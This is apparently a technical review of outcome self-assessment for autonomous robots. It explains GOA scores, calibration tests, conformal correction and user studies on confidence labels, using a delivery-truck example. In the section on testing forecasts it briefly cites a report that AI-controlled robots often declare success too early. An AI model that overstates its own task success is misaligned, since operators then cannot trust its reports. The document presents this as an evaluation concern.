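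GOA ignores the rewards after planning. The evaluator picks an outcome to measure and sorts its possible values into classes so that every run belongs to exactly one. The evaluator then numbers the classes from worst to best and chooses the lowest acceptable class, z*. The planner runs its rollouts and counts the share P(z) that ends in each class z. The ratio is

[Σ (z − z* + 1) P(z) over classes at or above z*] ÷ [Σ (z* − z) P(z) over classes below z*]

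and the usual formula maps it to a scale from −1 to +1.

The "+ 1" gives a result in the lowest acceptable class a gain of 1, so that class and the first unacceptable class have equal weight. A small side effect is that a score of zero no longer means the average class equals z*.

Suppose a delivery fails with probability 0.3, arrives late with probability 0.5 and arrives on time with probability 0.2. These outcomes are classes 1, 2 and 3, and the user accepts a late delivery, so z* = 2. The gains are 1 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.9 and the losses are 1 × 0.3 = 0.3. The ratio of gains to losses is 3 and the score is +0.5.

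Reward shaping can't change the GOA score if the policy stays the same. For example, with capture, eight-step delivery and four-step delivery as classes 1, 2 and 3, and z* = 2, the bold policy's GOA score is +0.60 under both the original and the shaped rewards. Its return-based score changed from −0.07 to +0.31.

### How class boundaries change the score

The evaluator's choice of classes now has some of the influence that the designer's rewards had before. Suppose the failures in the delivery example are either lost vehicles (probability 0.1) or vehicles that return with the cargo undelivered (probability 0.2). If these become separate classes, a lost vehicle is two classes below the threshold instead of one. The losses rise to 2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.2 = 0.4, and the score falls to +0.38. The table shows this and other ways to divide the same runs.

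| Classes from worst to best | Lowest acceptable class | Gains | Losses | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed 0.3, delivered 0.7 | Delivered | 0.7 | 0.3 | +0.40 |
| Failed 0.3, late 0.5, on time 0.2 | Late | 0.9 | 0.3 | +0.50 |
| Vehicle lost 0.1, returned undelivered 0.2, late 0.5, on time 0.2 | Late | 0.9 | 0.4 | +0.38 |
| Failed 0.3, very late 0.2, slightly late 0.3, on time 0.2 | Very late | 1.4 | 0.3 | +0.65 |

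Splitting an acceptable class can raise the score but never lower it, and splitting an unacceptable class can lower it but never raise it. A manufacturer could therefore raise its score by splitting its successes into many classes and putting all its failures into one.

Even classes that no run enters affect the score. If the evaluator inserts ten empty classes between "vehicle lost" and "returned undelivered", a lost vehicle is 12 classes below the threshold. The losses rise to 1.4 and the score falls to −0.22. An evaluator could add empty classes in good faith, to express how much worse it is to lose a vehicle than to bring it back. But choosing the number of empty classes amounts to choosing a penalty, which GOA was meant to make unnecessary.

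For a numerical outcome, the classes can be as fine as the measurement. Conlon and colleagues used 101 classes for the percentage of battery charge left, 61 for the arrival time in seconds and seven for the number of targets visited. They also mention the alternative of splitting battery charge into two classes at 50%. Suppose half of the flights end with 60% charge and half with 30%, and the user wants at least 51%. With two classes, the gains and losses are equal and the score is 0. With 101 classes, the average gain is 5, the average loss is 10.5 and the score is −0.35.

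With very fine classes, GOA is almost the same as the ordinary order-1 score computed on the measurement itself. The "+ 1" adds only one percentage point to each battery gain, but it has a large effect for targets because it equals a whole extra visit. A score of +0.5 for battery charge is therefore not directly comparable to a score of +0.5 for targets, even if both come from the same flights.

Assigning numbers to ranked rewards always adds an assumption about how far apart they are. *Deep Ordinal Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that ranks give the order of rewards but not the size of the differences between them, and *Ordinal Bucketing for Game Trees using Dynamic Quantile Approximation* (2019) adds that ranked rewards therefore cannot simply be summed. GOA sums them by assuming that neighbouring classes are equally far apart.

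*Ordinal Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2021) uses a medical example with three outcomes: the patient is healthy, unchanged or dead. Assigning numbers to these outcomes determines how many cures make up for a death. GOA would number them 3, 2 and 1. Suppose the standard is a healthy patient, so z* = 3. A treatment that cures 60% of patients and leaves the rest unchanged has gains of 0.6, losses of 0.4 and a score of +0.20. A second treatment cures 80% and kills 20%, so its gains are 0.8, its losses are 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 and its score is +0.33. GOA ranks the second treatment higher because its numbering makes a death only twice as bad as no improvement.

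Ranking outcomes instead of assigning them numbers does not necessarily help. One could count how often a patient on one treatment does better than a patient on the other. The patient on the deadly treatment does better in 32% of these comparisons and worse in 20%, so that treatment comes out ahead again. Someone still has to decide how bad a death is, because ranks alone do not contain that information.

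To compare GOA scores between tasks, the evaluator should choose one list of outcome classes for every task before running any rollouts. Also computing the two-class score is a useful check, because that score depends only on where the evaluator draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable outcomes. If using finer classes changes the ranking of two tasks, the change comes from how much better or worse the evaluator considers each class to be.

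### Other routes to a common scale

The probability of success is the easiest number to compare between unlike tasks. It does not depend on reward units, shaping or the number of classes, as long as success refers to an event in the world, such as an order arriving by noon. A company could use it to compare a truck with a drone, and its customers could check the stated probability against actual deliveries. The probability does not measure how bad a failure would be, so the routine delivery with a 99% chance of success would look better than the hiker search even if each failed delivery destroyed a vehicle. The definition of success also has to be equally strict in each task, because an 80% chance of meeting a one-hour deadline may be more impressive than a 95% chance of meeting a one-day deadline.

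The designer can also use a baseline policy's mean return as the threshold in each task. If the reward units change, the baseline's mean changes with them, so nobody has to convert z* by hand. The score then measures improvement over the baseline. On an easy road network where the baseline always delivers in two steps, for a return of 800, a new truck that always delivers in three steps scores −1. A very poor baseline can give a poor truck a positive score, as with the truck that averaged −1100 against a baseline of −1200.

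Reward shaping can still change the score when the threshold is a baseline policy's mean return. The cautious policy's mean return is −50, and with that threshold the bold policy scores 0. Under the shaped rewards from earlier, the cautious policy always returns 2900, so the threshold becomes 2900. The bold policy never exceeds that and sometimes returns 900, so its score drops to −1.

Israelsen and colleagues use a third scale to compare a quick solver with a trusted one. They divide the difference between the solvers' mean returns by the range of returns across a family of tasks. To show why, they imagine two solvers whose returns average 1 and 2 and hardly vary. The two distributions barely overlap, so the distance between them is close to its maximum on a standard measure. But if returns in the rest of the family range from −1000 to 1000, a difference of 1 is trivial.

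The choice of range has a large effect on the score. On their solver scale, 1 means that the two solvers are equally good and 0 means that the quick one is much worse. One pair of made-up distributions scores 0.667 when the range is 5 and 0.002 when it is 0.05. Dividing by a range in a similar way would let outcome assessment reflect the size of the stakes, which the ratio discards. For example, the bold policy's mean margin of −50 is 2.5% of a range of 2,000 points. However, one unusual task with enormous losses can stretch the range and make every other difference look small.

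A planner can also rank a task within a family of similar ones. Israelsen and colleagues generated 341 random road networks to train a model that predicts the trusted solver's returns. A company could score its truck on a similar collection and tell the dispatcher that today's network ranks 30th from the bottom out of 100. This rank does not depend on the steepness k, and many dispatchers would find it easier to understand than a score of −0.07.

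But a rank depends on the other tasks in the collection. If the company adds 100 easier networks, today's network ranks 30th out of 200 and seems to have become harder, even though the network itself hasn't changed. A rank also isn't an absolute measure. In a collection of very dangerous networks, the truck may lose its cargo on most runs even in the best-ranked network.

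## Testing the score against what actually happens

A planner can compute its score correctly from plenty of rollouts and still be wrong about what will happen on the road. To check its forecasts, the evaluator has to save one before each of many tasks and then compare them with the results. No single delivery can confirm or refute a score of −0.07, so along with the score, the record should include the threshold, the whole predicted return distribution, and the versions of the policy and world model that produced it.

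Such a record is easy to spoil. If dispatchers send only trucks with high scores, nobody learns whether the low scores were right, so some low-scoring trucks have to go too, preferably where a failure would do little harm. If a supervisor takes over whenever a run goes badly, the results reflect the supervisor's performance as well as the robot's. The robot also shouldn't decide whether it has succeeded. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (Grid Robotics, 2026), a review of robots controlled by general-purpose AI models, reports that such robots often declare success too early. In one simulated test, the average scores of two systems fell from 83.2 to 63.5 and from 42.0 to 26.1 when the software stopped indicating whether they had succeeded.

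### Brier scores and calibration curves

The Brier score is the average of (p − y)² over all tasks, where p is the forecast probability of success and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The penalty for a 90% forecast is 0.01 if the truck delivers and 0.81 if it doesn't.

Suppose a planner forecasts a 90% chance of success for each of 100 deliveries and a 60% chance for each of another 100. In the first group 80 deliveries succeed, and in the second 55 do. A calibration curve plots the forecast on the horizontal axis and the observed success rate on the vertical axis, so accurate forecasts lie on the diagonal. Both of these points lie below it, which means the planner is overconfident. The average vertical distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of tasks in each group, is the expected calibration error, here 7.5 percentage points.

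In a group of tasks that share the forecast p, and of which a fraction f succeed, the Brier score equals

(p − f)² + f(1 − f)

The term (p − f)² comes from poor calibration, meaning a gap between the forecast p and the group's success rate f. The term f(1 − f) remains even if the two match, and it is small when nearly all the tasks in the group end the same way.

| Forecasts for the same 200 deliveries | Calibration error | Brier score |
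|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60%, as made | 7.5 points | 0.210 |
| 67.5% every time | 0 | 0.219 |
| 80% and 55%, corrected afterwards | 0 | 0.204 |

A planner that always forecasts the overall success rate of 67.5% is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between deliveries. It has a worse Brier score than the overconfident planner, which could distinguish safer deliveries from riskier ones. Reporting only calibration error can therefore make a poor forecaster look excellent.

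### Which scores convert to probabilities

An order-0 score converts directly to a probability (+0.8 is a forecast of 90%), but an order-1 score does not.

The published calibration results avoid this problem by using order 0. Israelsen and colleagues cite the forecasting studies by Acharya and colleagues as evidence that such self-assessments can be calibrated. Those studies forecast the probability of success, so their Brier scores support the order-0 score but not the order-1 score that Israelsen and colleagues recommend.

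The studies of generalized outcome assessment (GOA) use order 1, and none includes a test of the score as a probability. In their 2024 work with a ground robot, Conlon and colleagues report GOA on a scale from 0 to 1, which makes it look like a probability. Their printed formula, 1/(1 + e^(−UPM/LPM)), cannot go below 0.5 because the ratio is never negative. They nevertheless report values near zero, so their software presumably used a different formula. Taking the logarithm of the ratio first would give UPM/(UPM + LPM), which runs from 0 to 1. For the bold policy from earlier sections, this score is 340/730, or 47%, but the truck delivers in 70% of runs.

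An evaluator can still test an order-1 forecast without converting it. If the prediction is right, then on average the gain above the threshold in a real run equals the predicted upper partial moment (UPM) and the shortfall equals the predicted lower partial moment (LPM). For tasks on the same reward scale, the evaluator can compare the total of the predicted UPMs with the total of the actual gains, then do the same for the LPMs and the shortfalls. This works even if no task is repeated. But the test is imprecise, since after 100 real runs of the bold policy, the observed score would have a margin of ±0.22, the same as a score from 100 rollouts.

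Another option is to fit a curve to past scores and results, for example by finding that trucks with scores near +0.5 delivered 85% of the time. That curve would hold only for tasks with a similar balance of gains and losses.

### The aircraft studies

In their 2022 study, Conlon and colleagues used both the original reward-based score and GOA to assess a surveillance drone's simulated flights. The mission had one target area, and the outcomes were whether the drone could hold a given altitude and keep its sensors on the target.

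In 2025, Conlon and colleagues extended the mission to six targets. The drone was a simulated fixed-wing aircraft with a 2.6-metre wingspan, flown in the physics simulator Gazebo. They trained a recurrent network on 40,000 one-minute flights with random control movements. Every second, the planner used the network to compare possible sequences of actions and carried out only the first action of the best sequence. The drone had 60 seconds to pass within 25 metres of as many targets as possible, either in still air or in a constant wind of 7.07 metres per second.

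They simulated 25 flights in each condition and computed GOA at every possible threshold for three outcomes. The table gives the mean of each outcome, with the standard deviation in brackets, and GOA at some thresholds.

| Outcome | Still air | Wind | Threshold | GOA in still air | GOA in wind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery left | 52% (23) | 27% (23) | At least 40% | Above +0.5 | Below −0.5 |
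| Time to first target | 17 s (4) | 16 s (8) | Within 20 s | Above +0.5 | Above +0.5 |
| Targets visited | 3 (0) | 2.5 (1) | At least 3 | +1 | Between −0.2 and +0.2 |
| Targets visited | 3 (0) | 2.5 (1) | At least 4 | −1 | Below −0.5 |

GOA mostly fell when the wind rose, as it should, except at the threshold of four targets, where the drone scored slightly higher in wind. In still air it always visited exactly three, while in wind it occasionally visited four and sometimes none. This is the effect described earlier, in which a wider spread raises the score of a policy that usually falls short.

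None of this tests whether the scores were right. Conlon and colleagues computed GOA from the same flights that showed the drone's performance, so the score was almost certain to follow the change in performance. A real test would have used the first 25 flights to make a forecast and separate flights to check it. The paper also leaves unclear how much the results depend on the learned model. Its flow diagram shows the neural network producing the rollouts, but its description of the experiment shows Gazebo producing them. If Gazebo did, errors in the network affected the results only by making the drone fly badly.

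The battery results show why a check would matter. The paper labels any score above +0.5 "very good" and interprets it as high certainty of success. If battery levels roughly followed a bell curve, a mean of 52% and a standard deviation of 23 points would give the drone only about a 70% chance of finishing with at least 40%. In the wind, where the label was "very bad", the chance would be about 29%, so an operator who took either label literally would be wrong about three times in ten.

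### A low score caused by the solver

The truck that Israelsen and colleagues simulated with an unfinished policy scored −1 on a road network where an optimal policy did well.

Suppose, for example, that the truck starts six steps from the goal and the solver stops value iteration after three rounds. Value iteration starts with an estimate of zero for every state and updates every estimate each round. After one round, only states one step from the goal have an estimate that includes the +1000 for delivery, and each further round extends this by one step. Every route from the start that avoids the gang therefore has the same estimated return of −300, from three penalties of 100. The resulting policy avoids a nearby gang but doesn't favour moves towards the goal. The truck may circle until the gang catches it or the rollout reaches its step limit, and either way the return is negative. With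 a finished policy, the same truck could deliver in six steps for a return of +400.

A calibration test would not show whether a low outcome assessment score comes from a hard task or a poor policy. If a poor policy makes the truck fail every time and the planner forecasts certain failure, the Brier score is a perfect 0. The forecast is correct for that policy, but a dispatcher would be wrong to blame the road network. A low outcome assessment score shows that the task is hard only if the policy is close to the best available.

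The simplest check is to let the solver run longer, repeat the rollouts and see whether the score changes. For a planner that uses Monte Carlo tree search, the designer can double the number of futures it simulates at each step. Israelsen and colleagues use this planner as an example of how the factors of self-confidence interact, because reducing its samples lowers the solver-quality score and can also change the outcome score by weakening the policy. Reporting both scores would warn the dispatcher of this if the reference solver used to judge quality is good.

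### A confident score about the wrong world

Errors in the world model are more dangerous because they can produce high scores. In their 2024 study, Conlon and colleagues had a simulated robot drive to a goal within 60 seconds, along a route with rough ground and then a wall across it, neither of which was in the world model. GOA, computed from ten rollouts, started high and fell only when the robot sensed the rough ground after about 20 seconds. It dropped to almost zero at about 40 seconds, when the robot sensed the wall. The robot could not drive around obstacles, so it never had a chance of reaching the goal. Conlon and colleagues propose reassessment during the task as a remedy for stale predictions, but here it came too late to help anyone deciding whether to send the robot.

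The study calculates the "accuracy" of GOA by comparing occasional assessments with assessments repeated at every time step, which serve as the truth. This measures how out of date a score becomes between assessments. It does not measure how well the scores match what actually happens, because both kinds of assessment relied on the same world model and were confidently wrong until the robot saw the wall.

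Conlon and colleagues also developed a direct test of the world model. For each coordinate of the robot's position, they calculated the surprise index, which is the probability the model gives to all positions less likely than the observed one. If the model predicts 3 metres with a standard deviation of 0.5 and the robot is at 2 metres, the index is about 0.05. They took the lowest index among the coordinates as the model quality at that moment and averaged it over each run. They did 20 runs per condition in simulation and 20 with a real wheeled robot. For the real robot, sandbags served as the rough ground and a cardboard box blocked the path.

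| What the world model lacked | Simulated robot | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Rough ground | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| An obstacle across the path | 0.08 | 0.26 |

The measure clearly separated the three conditions, but the values of 0.88 and 0.91 are suspiciously high. If a model's probabilities are exactly right, the surprise index for one coordinate averages 0.5, and the lowest index among several coordinates averages less than that. Such high values mean the robot stayed much closer to the predicted path than the model's probabilities implied, so the predicted spread was too wide. In some of the simulations, the researchers set a minimum spread of about a metre to avoid overconfident predictions. A wide spread prevents false alarms but also hides small errors, which matter because a model that is slightly wrong at every step can still badly mispredict the total return.

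A simulator can also misrepresent time. In the 2025 drone study, Gazebo paused after every action until the planner sent the next one, which a real aircraft cannot do. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* describes a test of eight AI models on simulated city routes, with the simulation either paused or left running while the model computed. On the same hard routes, the safe success rate was 19.8% with the pauses and 0.7% without them.

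### Correcting the forecast with past runs

Guyer and Dietterich use conformal prediction, a statistical method that corrects forecasts using the outcomes of earlier ones. For a truck with 99 recorded real deliveries, the planner would compute α for each delivery, which is the share of predicted returns that were below the actual return. If the predictions were accurate, about 10 of the 99 values would be below 0.1. If 25 are, bad results are more common than predicted.

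For a new delivery, let F be the predicted probability of a return below z*. With n past runs, the corrected probability is

(number of past α values below F) / (n + 1) + 1 / (2n + 2)

If F is 10%, this gives 25/100 + 1/200 = 25.5%. The chance of an acceptable delivery drops from 90% to 74.5%, and the order-0 score drops from +0.80 to +0.49.

The same record also gives prediction intervals for the return. For an 80% interval, the planner takes the 80th smallest of the 99 distances between α and ½. If this distance is 0.40, the interval runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the new predicted distribution. If the model is overconfident, more actual returns fall near the edges of its predictions, so the distance might be 0.47, which widens the interval to the 3rd through 97th percentiles.

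These intervals contain the actual return at least 80% of the time, however poor the model is, as long as the new task comes from the same mix of tasks as the record. If the gang changes its habits, the guarantee no longer applies. The 80% is also an average over all tasks, so the intervals might contain the return 95% of the time on easy road networks and 50% on hard ones. The method assumes that no two values are equal. The truck's returns come in multiples of 100, so its designer would have to add tiny random amounts to break ties, as Guyer and Dietterich did.

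The researchers tested the method on battles in the computer game StarCraft II and on a simulated river network with invasive tamarisk trees. In the game, the return was the number of enemy units destroyed minus the number lost. For each test, they used 2,500 episodes to train a model that predicts returns, 2,500 to correct it and 5,000 to test it, and they repeated this with five random splits of the data. Intervals meant to cover 80% of returns covered 80.32% in the game and 79.89% in the river simulation.

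The calibration error of the forecast probabilities was 1.3 percentage points in the game and 0.4 on the river. Both errors are small, but the 99% minimum in an autonomy contract is only one point below 100%. Guyer and Dietterich did not test the uncorrected forecasts, so it is unclear how much of the accuracy came from the correction.

### A second model that checks the forecast

Cao, Crandall and Goodrich (2023), in *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment*, trained a second model to predict whether a robot's forecast of its own success or failure would be correct. The original forecast was made during a run by checking whether the assumptions behind the robot's software still held and comparing the situation with similar ones in past data. It predicted success if the estimated probability of success was above 50%. The second model used the similarity of the past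 cases, the confidence level of the original forecast, the share of the predicted total cost already incurred, and the share of the task completed.

They tested this on a simulated robot driving to a charger and on a real Sawyer arm arranging blocks. Besides calibration error, they measured discrimination, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A value of 0.5 means the model does no better than guessing.

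| Method | Driving: calibration error | Driving: discrimination | Arm: calibration error | Arm: discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecast | 9.2% | 0.916 | 24.4% | 0.774 |
| Original method with more training data | 3.9% | 0.985 | 17.1% | 0.886 |
| Second model | 0.7% | 0.939 | 2.6% | 0.948 |

The improvement for the real arm is impressive, but a simpler method might be enough if the user only needs calibration. In the driving task, an S-shaped curve fitted to past forecasts and results also reduced the calibration error to 0.7%. Such a curve cannot improve discrimination much, because it leaves the order of the forecasts unchanged.

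The discrimination figures are also not strictly comparable. A positive case is a successful run for the original forecast but a correct forecast for the second model, and one may be easier to predict than the other. In addition, Cao and colleagues count samples rather than runs. The test data for the arm contained 5,612 samples, but each run supplied a series of samples that all share the same result, so the number of independent successes and failures must be much smaller.

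This method has less information when the score is computed before departure. The robot has not yet completed any of the task or incurred any cost, so two of the four facts are the same for every run. In the driving task, models that used only two of the facts had discrimination between 0.675 and 0.881, all below the original forecast's 0.916.

### Repeated trials from the same state

The most direct way to check a forecast is to repeat the same situation many times and count the successes. In *Make π0.5 Learn to Call Astra for Reliable Robot Manipulation*, Sun, Li and Tian (2026) did this for π0.5, a policy that turns camera images and written instructions into robot arm movements. They saved a simulator's state partway through a task, let the policy continue from there repeatedly, and estimated its chance of success as the fraction of runs that succeeded. They used 5,055 such states to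 train a small network that decides when the policy needs help from GPT-6 Astra, a much slower general-purpose model.

They then checked the timing of the network's requests for help by running π0.5 alone five times from each saved state. It succeeded in 77.63% of attempts from 59 states where the first request occurred, and in 50.77% from 13 states just before Astra took control. In the 139 runs with no requests, π0.5 always succeeded. The requests therefore occurred in harder situations, but π0.5 could usually have succeeded without help. In one group of tasks, it succeeded in 95.79% of attempts after a request.

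Sun and colleagues did not plot the network's forecasts against these success rates, so the results show that the forecasts are informative but not that they are calibrated. Five attempts are also too few to measure the chance of success for any single state, since a policy with a 78% chance will succeed in all five about 29% of the time. The number of successful runs rose from 191 to 195 out of 200 with the help, which could easily be chance.

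This test needs a simulator because a real robot cannot return to exactly the same state. A delivery truck, for example, will never meet the same gang in the same positions twice, so a real-world test has to pool deliveries with similar forecasts instead.

### How many real runs are enough?

The standard error of a success rate f measured over n independent runs is √(f(1 − f)/n). With eight successes in ten runs, the 95% margin is about ±25 percentage points, so the true rate could be as low as about 55%. The table gives approximate numbers for more useful tests.

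| Purpose of the test | Real runs needed |
|---|---|
| Measure a success rate near 80% to within 10 points | 60 |
| Have an 80% chance of detecting that a forecast of 80% should be 70% | 140 |
| Draw a calibration curve with five evenly spaced groups, each accurate to within 10 points | 330 |
| Compute a 99% conformal interval | 99 or more |

A few dozen runs can therefore be enough to reveal a wildly wrong forecast, and a few hundred can be enough to plot a useful calibration curve, provided every group of forecasts has enough runs. If 300 of the 330 deliveries had forecasts above 90%, the curve would show almost nothing about the riskier deliveries.

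Few studies reach these numbers with real robots. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* warns that a difference of a few percentage points over a handful of real trials rarely supports a conclusion, and notes that many headline results come from single runs. It recommends screening systems in simulation before testing them on real robots. Simulated success can track real success closely, but in the example it cites, this depended on first reducing the differences in control and appearance between the simulator and the real setup.

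By that standard, the evidence for outcome assessment is thin. The doughnut truck's scores, both aircraft studies, the forecasts by Acharya and colleagues, the conformal intervals and the success rates for π0.5 all come from simulation alone. Cao and colleagues used a real robot arm, but they tested a different kind of self-assessment. The 60 real runs in the 2024 study by Conlon and colleagues tested the measure of model quality, not the outcome score.

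That study also included ten live demonstrations, which come closest to a real test of GOA. A box blocked the robot's path, the robot reported very low confidence, and a supervisor steered it around the box. The robot then reported very high confidence and drove to the goal. The supervisor was the paper's first author, who knew what the robot would face. Even if the robot reached the goal in all ten runs, its true success rate after reporting very high confidence could be as low as 74%.

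## Reporting the score to the person who decides

A score of −0.07 alone gives a dispatcher little guidance on whether to send the truck. The Colorado researchers therefore usually convert the score into one of five labels, from "very bad" to "very good". The designer picks four cut points that divide the scale from −1 to +1 into a range for each label. *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) presents the label in a sentence, such as "The green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal".

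The cut points differ from paper to paper. In their 2024 study of a ground robot, Conlon and colleagues used a scale from 0 to 1, which the table converts to a scale from -1 to 1 by doubling each value and subtracting 1. The last column comes from their 2025 drone study.

| Label | 2022 study | 2024 study, converted | 2025 drone study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very bad | Below −0.75 | Below −0.5 | −0.5 or lower |
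| Bad | −0.75 to −0.25 | −0.5 to −0.2 | −0.5 to −0.1 |
| Fair | −0.25 to +0.25 | −0.2 to +0.2 | −0.1 to +0.2 |
| Good | +0.25 to +0.75 | +0.2 to +0.5 | +0.2 to +0.5 |
| Very good | Above +0.75 | Above +0.5 | Above +0.5 |

A score of +0.6 is "good" in the first scheme and "very good" in the other two. A score of −0.15 is "bad" for the drone but "fair" for both ground robots. A later example in the drone paper puts the lower limit for "fair" at −0.2 instead of −0.1.

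Labels also hide sampling error. With 25 rollouts, as in the drone study, the bold truck's estimated score could easily fall anywhere between −0.50 and +0.36, so the dispatcher might see "bad", "fair" or "good" for the same truck on the same roads.

### Labels that sound like probabilities

The five labels avoid probability words such as "likely" and "highly unlikely", but their official explanations still describe probabilities. In the 2022 study, "fair" means an equal chance of exceeding or falling short of the user's expectations. In the drone study, "good" means a high but not certain chance of success. Israelsen and colleagues make a similar slip when they write that a moderately positive score makes a net gain more likely in an average run. These interpretations would be reasonable for an order-0 score, but the scores in these papers are order 1.

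Suppose a run returns +1000 with a probability of 1% and −1 with a probability of 99%, and z* = 0. The UPM is 0.01 × 1000 = 10, the LPM is 0.99 × 1 = 0.99, and the score is

(10 − 0.99) / (10 + 0.99) = +0.82

The run fails 99 times in 100, yet all three schemes label this "very good", and a designer who preferred probability terms would probably call success "highly likely". With the signs reversed, the run succeeds 99 times in 100 but scores −0.82 and is labelled "very bad".

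The score contains useful information here, because the average gain is ten times the average loss. But a user who reads the label as a probability will misjudge the chance of success and won't learn that the result depends on one rare, enormous gain.

The error is smaller in ordinary tasks but still present. The robot in the 2022 study earned 100 points for reaching its goal and lost 100 for driving into a crater and 1 for each move. If a successful trip takes 30 moves and a failed one ends in a crater after 15, the gain is 70 and the shortfall is 115. The label "fair" then covers success rates from about 50% to 73%, although its explanation describes an even chance.

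A designer who wants a label that describes the chance of success should compute it from the order-0 score. "Very good" would then mean a success rate above 87.5% with the 2022 cut points and above 75% with the others. Users can't tell which cut points apply, so it is simpler to give them the percentage.

### What the decision required in the truck study

McGinley and Ahmed describe the largest test of these reports with human users, which had 255 participants recruited and paid through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Each participant saw 30 delivery problems, one at a time, and chose either to send the truck or cancel the run. A successful delivery earned 1 point, a capture lost 1 point, and cancelling lost 0.25. One group saw a verbal report of the outcome score, one saw a report on the quality of the truck's solver, one saw both, and one saw neither.

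If p is the chance of delivery, sending the truck earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points on average. This is better than cancelling if

2p − 1 > −0.25, so p > 0.375

A participant who wanted the most points should therefore have sent every truck with a better than 37.5% chance of delivery. The participant cannot tell from the order-1 score alone which trucks those are, because the break-even score depends on a step penalty that the participant never sees. A truck with the same gains and losses as the bold truck, but a 37.5% chance of delivery, scores −0.63 when the penalty is 100 points of reward per step and −0.25 when it is 1 point.

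This can lead to bad decisions. With the larger penalty, a truck that delivers half the time scores −0.46, which is "bad" in all three schemes. A participant who cancels it loses 0.25 points, but would lose nothing on average by sending it. The run that scored +0.82 has the opposite problem, because sending the truck would lose 0.98 points on average.

An order-0 score would have worked, with a break-even point of exactly −0.25, if it had counted the same event as the study. Every delivery earned the point, however slow, so a threshold that also required delivery within ten steps would have understated the chance of earning it.

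The calculation extends to other stakes. If a success is worth B, a failure costs C and cancelling costs D, sending pays when

p > (C − D) / (B + C)

If the penalty for a capture were 5 points instead of 1, the break-even chance would rise from 37.5% to about 79%. A dispatcher can adjust for this when given a probability, but not when given only a label.

According to McGinley and Ahmed, seeing either report or both nevertheless strongly improved participants' total scores, slightly raised their trust in the truck and hardly changed how long they took to decide. Israelsen and colleagues add that the group with both reports did significantly better than the others. They see the small rise in trust as a good sign, because the task was hard and a large rise could have meant that people trusted the truck merely because it came with a report.

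The order-1 score may have worked well enough because the problems were so similar. When the rewards stay the same, a higher score usually goes with a higher chance of delivery, and participants could learn which labels were worth acting on. The study shows that a report is better than none, but it doesn't show that the order-1 score is the best thing to report, because no group saw the probability of delivery itself.

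### A follow-up with control of the robot

The 155 participants in the 2022 study had more to do. They supervised a simulated robot on a partly hidden map and could drive it themselves, let it drive itself or abort the task. They lost 5 bonus points for failing, 3 for aborting and 0.1 for each manual move. Aborting was therefore better than leaving the robot in control only if the robot's chance of success was below 40%, so the choice again depended on a probability.

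Teams failed significantly less often when the robot displayed a label based on its outcome score than when it displayed nothing. They also aborted more often, perhaps because they took a poor label as a sign that the task was hard. Self-reported trust rose slightly, but not significantly.

Some participants' robots displayed randomly chosen labels. Conlon and colleagues unfortunately left these participants out of the statistical comparison. Including them could have shown whether the content of the label mattered or whether any message made people more careful.

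### Letting the user look behind the score

McGinley and Ahmed's 2020 prototype for a lunar rover lets users examine the score before deciding whether to send the rover to collect rock samples. Users can move between the thresholds marked on the return distribution and see how the reported confidence changes. A terrain map beside the distribution lets them connect a return on the graph to how the drive would end.

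For the run that scored +0.82, such a display would show a tall bar just below the threshold and a tiny one far above it. McGinley and Ahmed also hoped it would preserve the operator's trust after a failure. If the rover reports low confidence and the operator can see that several obstacles are hard to avoid, a crash is less likely to come as a shock.

The paper describes only a prototype and a plan to reuse the truck study's scoring rules and record which parts of the display people used, so the benefit is unproven. To discourage users from searching for a flattering score, the display should always show the threshold they chose in advance.

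### How people understand stated success rates

If a percentage is better than a label, it matters whether people without technical training can use the percentage. Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this for general-purpose robot arms in *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*. They recruited 112 people online and excluded 11 who did not finish or failed attention checks. Each participant considered 16 household tasks, such as moving a bottle of tea to a refrigerator, using success rates and videos from published robot evaluations.

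Before each task, participants saw some combination of four facts:

- the robot's estimated success rate on the task
- the most likely way it would fail
- its recorded success rate on a similar task
- how it had failed on that similar task

Every participant saw all 16 combinations, including one with no information. They rated their trust and confidence, then watched a video of the robot succeeding or failing, chosen at random according to the task's real success rate. The estimates they saw were actually recorded results, so the study tested how people respond to accurate estimates, which a real robot may not be able to provide.

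Higher success rates made people more willing to trust the robot and have it do the task at home. Descriptions of failures did not have this effect, but most participants still found them useful.

| Information | Participants who found it useful |
|---|---|
| Estimated success rate | 79% |
| Estimated failure | 63% |
| Success rate on a similar task | 84% |
| Failure on a similar task | 71% |

Participants disagreed about which source to believe. In written answers, 31 preferred real data and 30 preferred estimates. Nineteen said the value of real data depended on how similar the tasks were. A few used their own cutoffs, including one who felt uneasy about any estimate below 70%.

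Only the estimated success rate significantly improved predictions of whether the robot would succeed. With it, participants were right 61.9% of the time, but the average success rate was about 66%, so predicting success every time would have been slightly more accurate. Accuracy was low partly because Sheidlower and colleagues inferred predictions from confidence ratings and counted a neutral answer as a prediction of failure.

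Participants in the study may also have been overconfident. When they were most confident that the robot would succeed, its estimated success rate averaged only about 76%. A dispatcher who reads "70% chance of delivery" might also be overconfident, so it may help to add that the gang catches the truck in 30 of 100 runs.

In a smaller follow-up, 14 people watched a real robot arm put soup cans on a shelf and sometimes drop them. They too rated all four kinds of information as useful, but their worries were more concrete. One asked whether a failure would damage anything or hurt anyone, and another pictured a can hitting a ceramic floor. Sheidlower and colleagues recommend reporting both the most common failure and the worst one.

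### A report for the truck

The bold truck's report could look like this, assuming that 10,000 rollouts produced each result in the expected proportion. The ranges are 95% margins for sampling error.

| Item | Report |
|---|---|
| Acceptable result (threshold) | Delivery within ten steps without capture (z* = 0) |
| Chance of an acceptable result | 70% (69% to 71%) |
| Usual failure | Capture, in 30 runs out of 100 |
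| Order-1 outcome score | −0.07 (−0.09 to −0.05) |
| Worst simulated result | Capture after three steps, return −1300 |
| Rollouts | 10,000, none stopped by the step limit |
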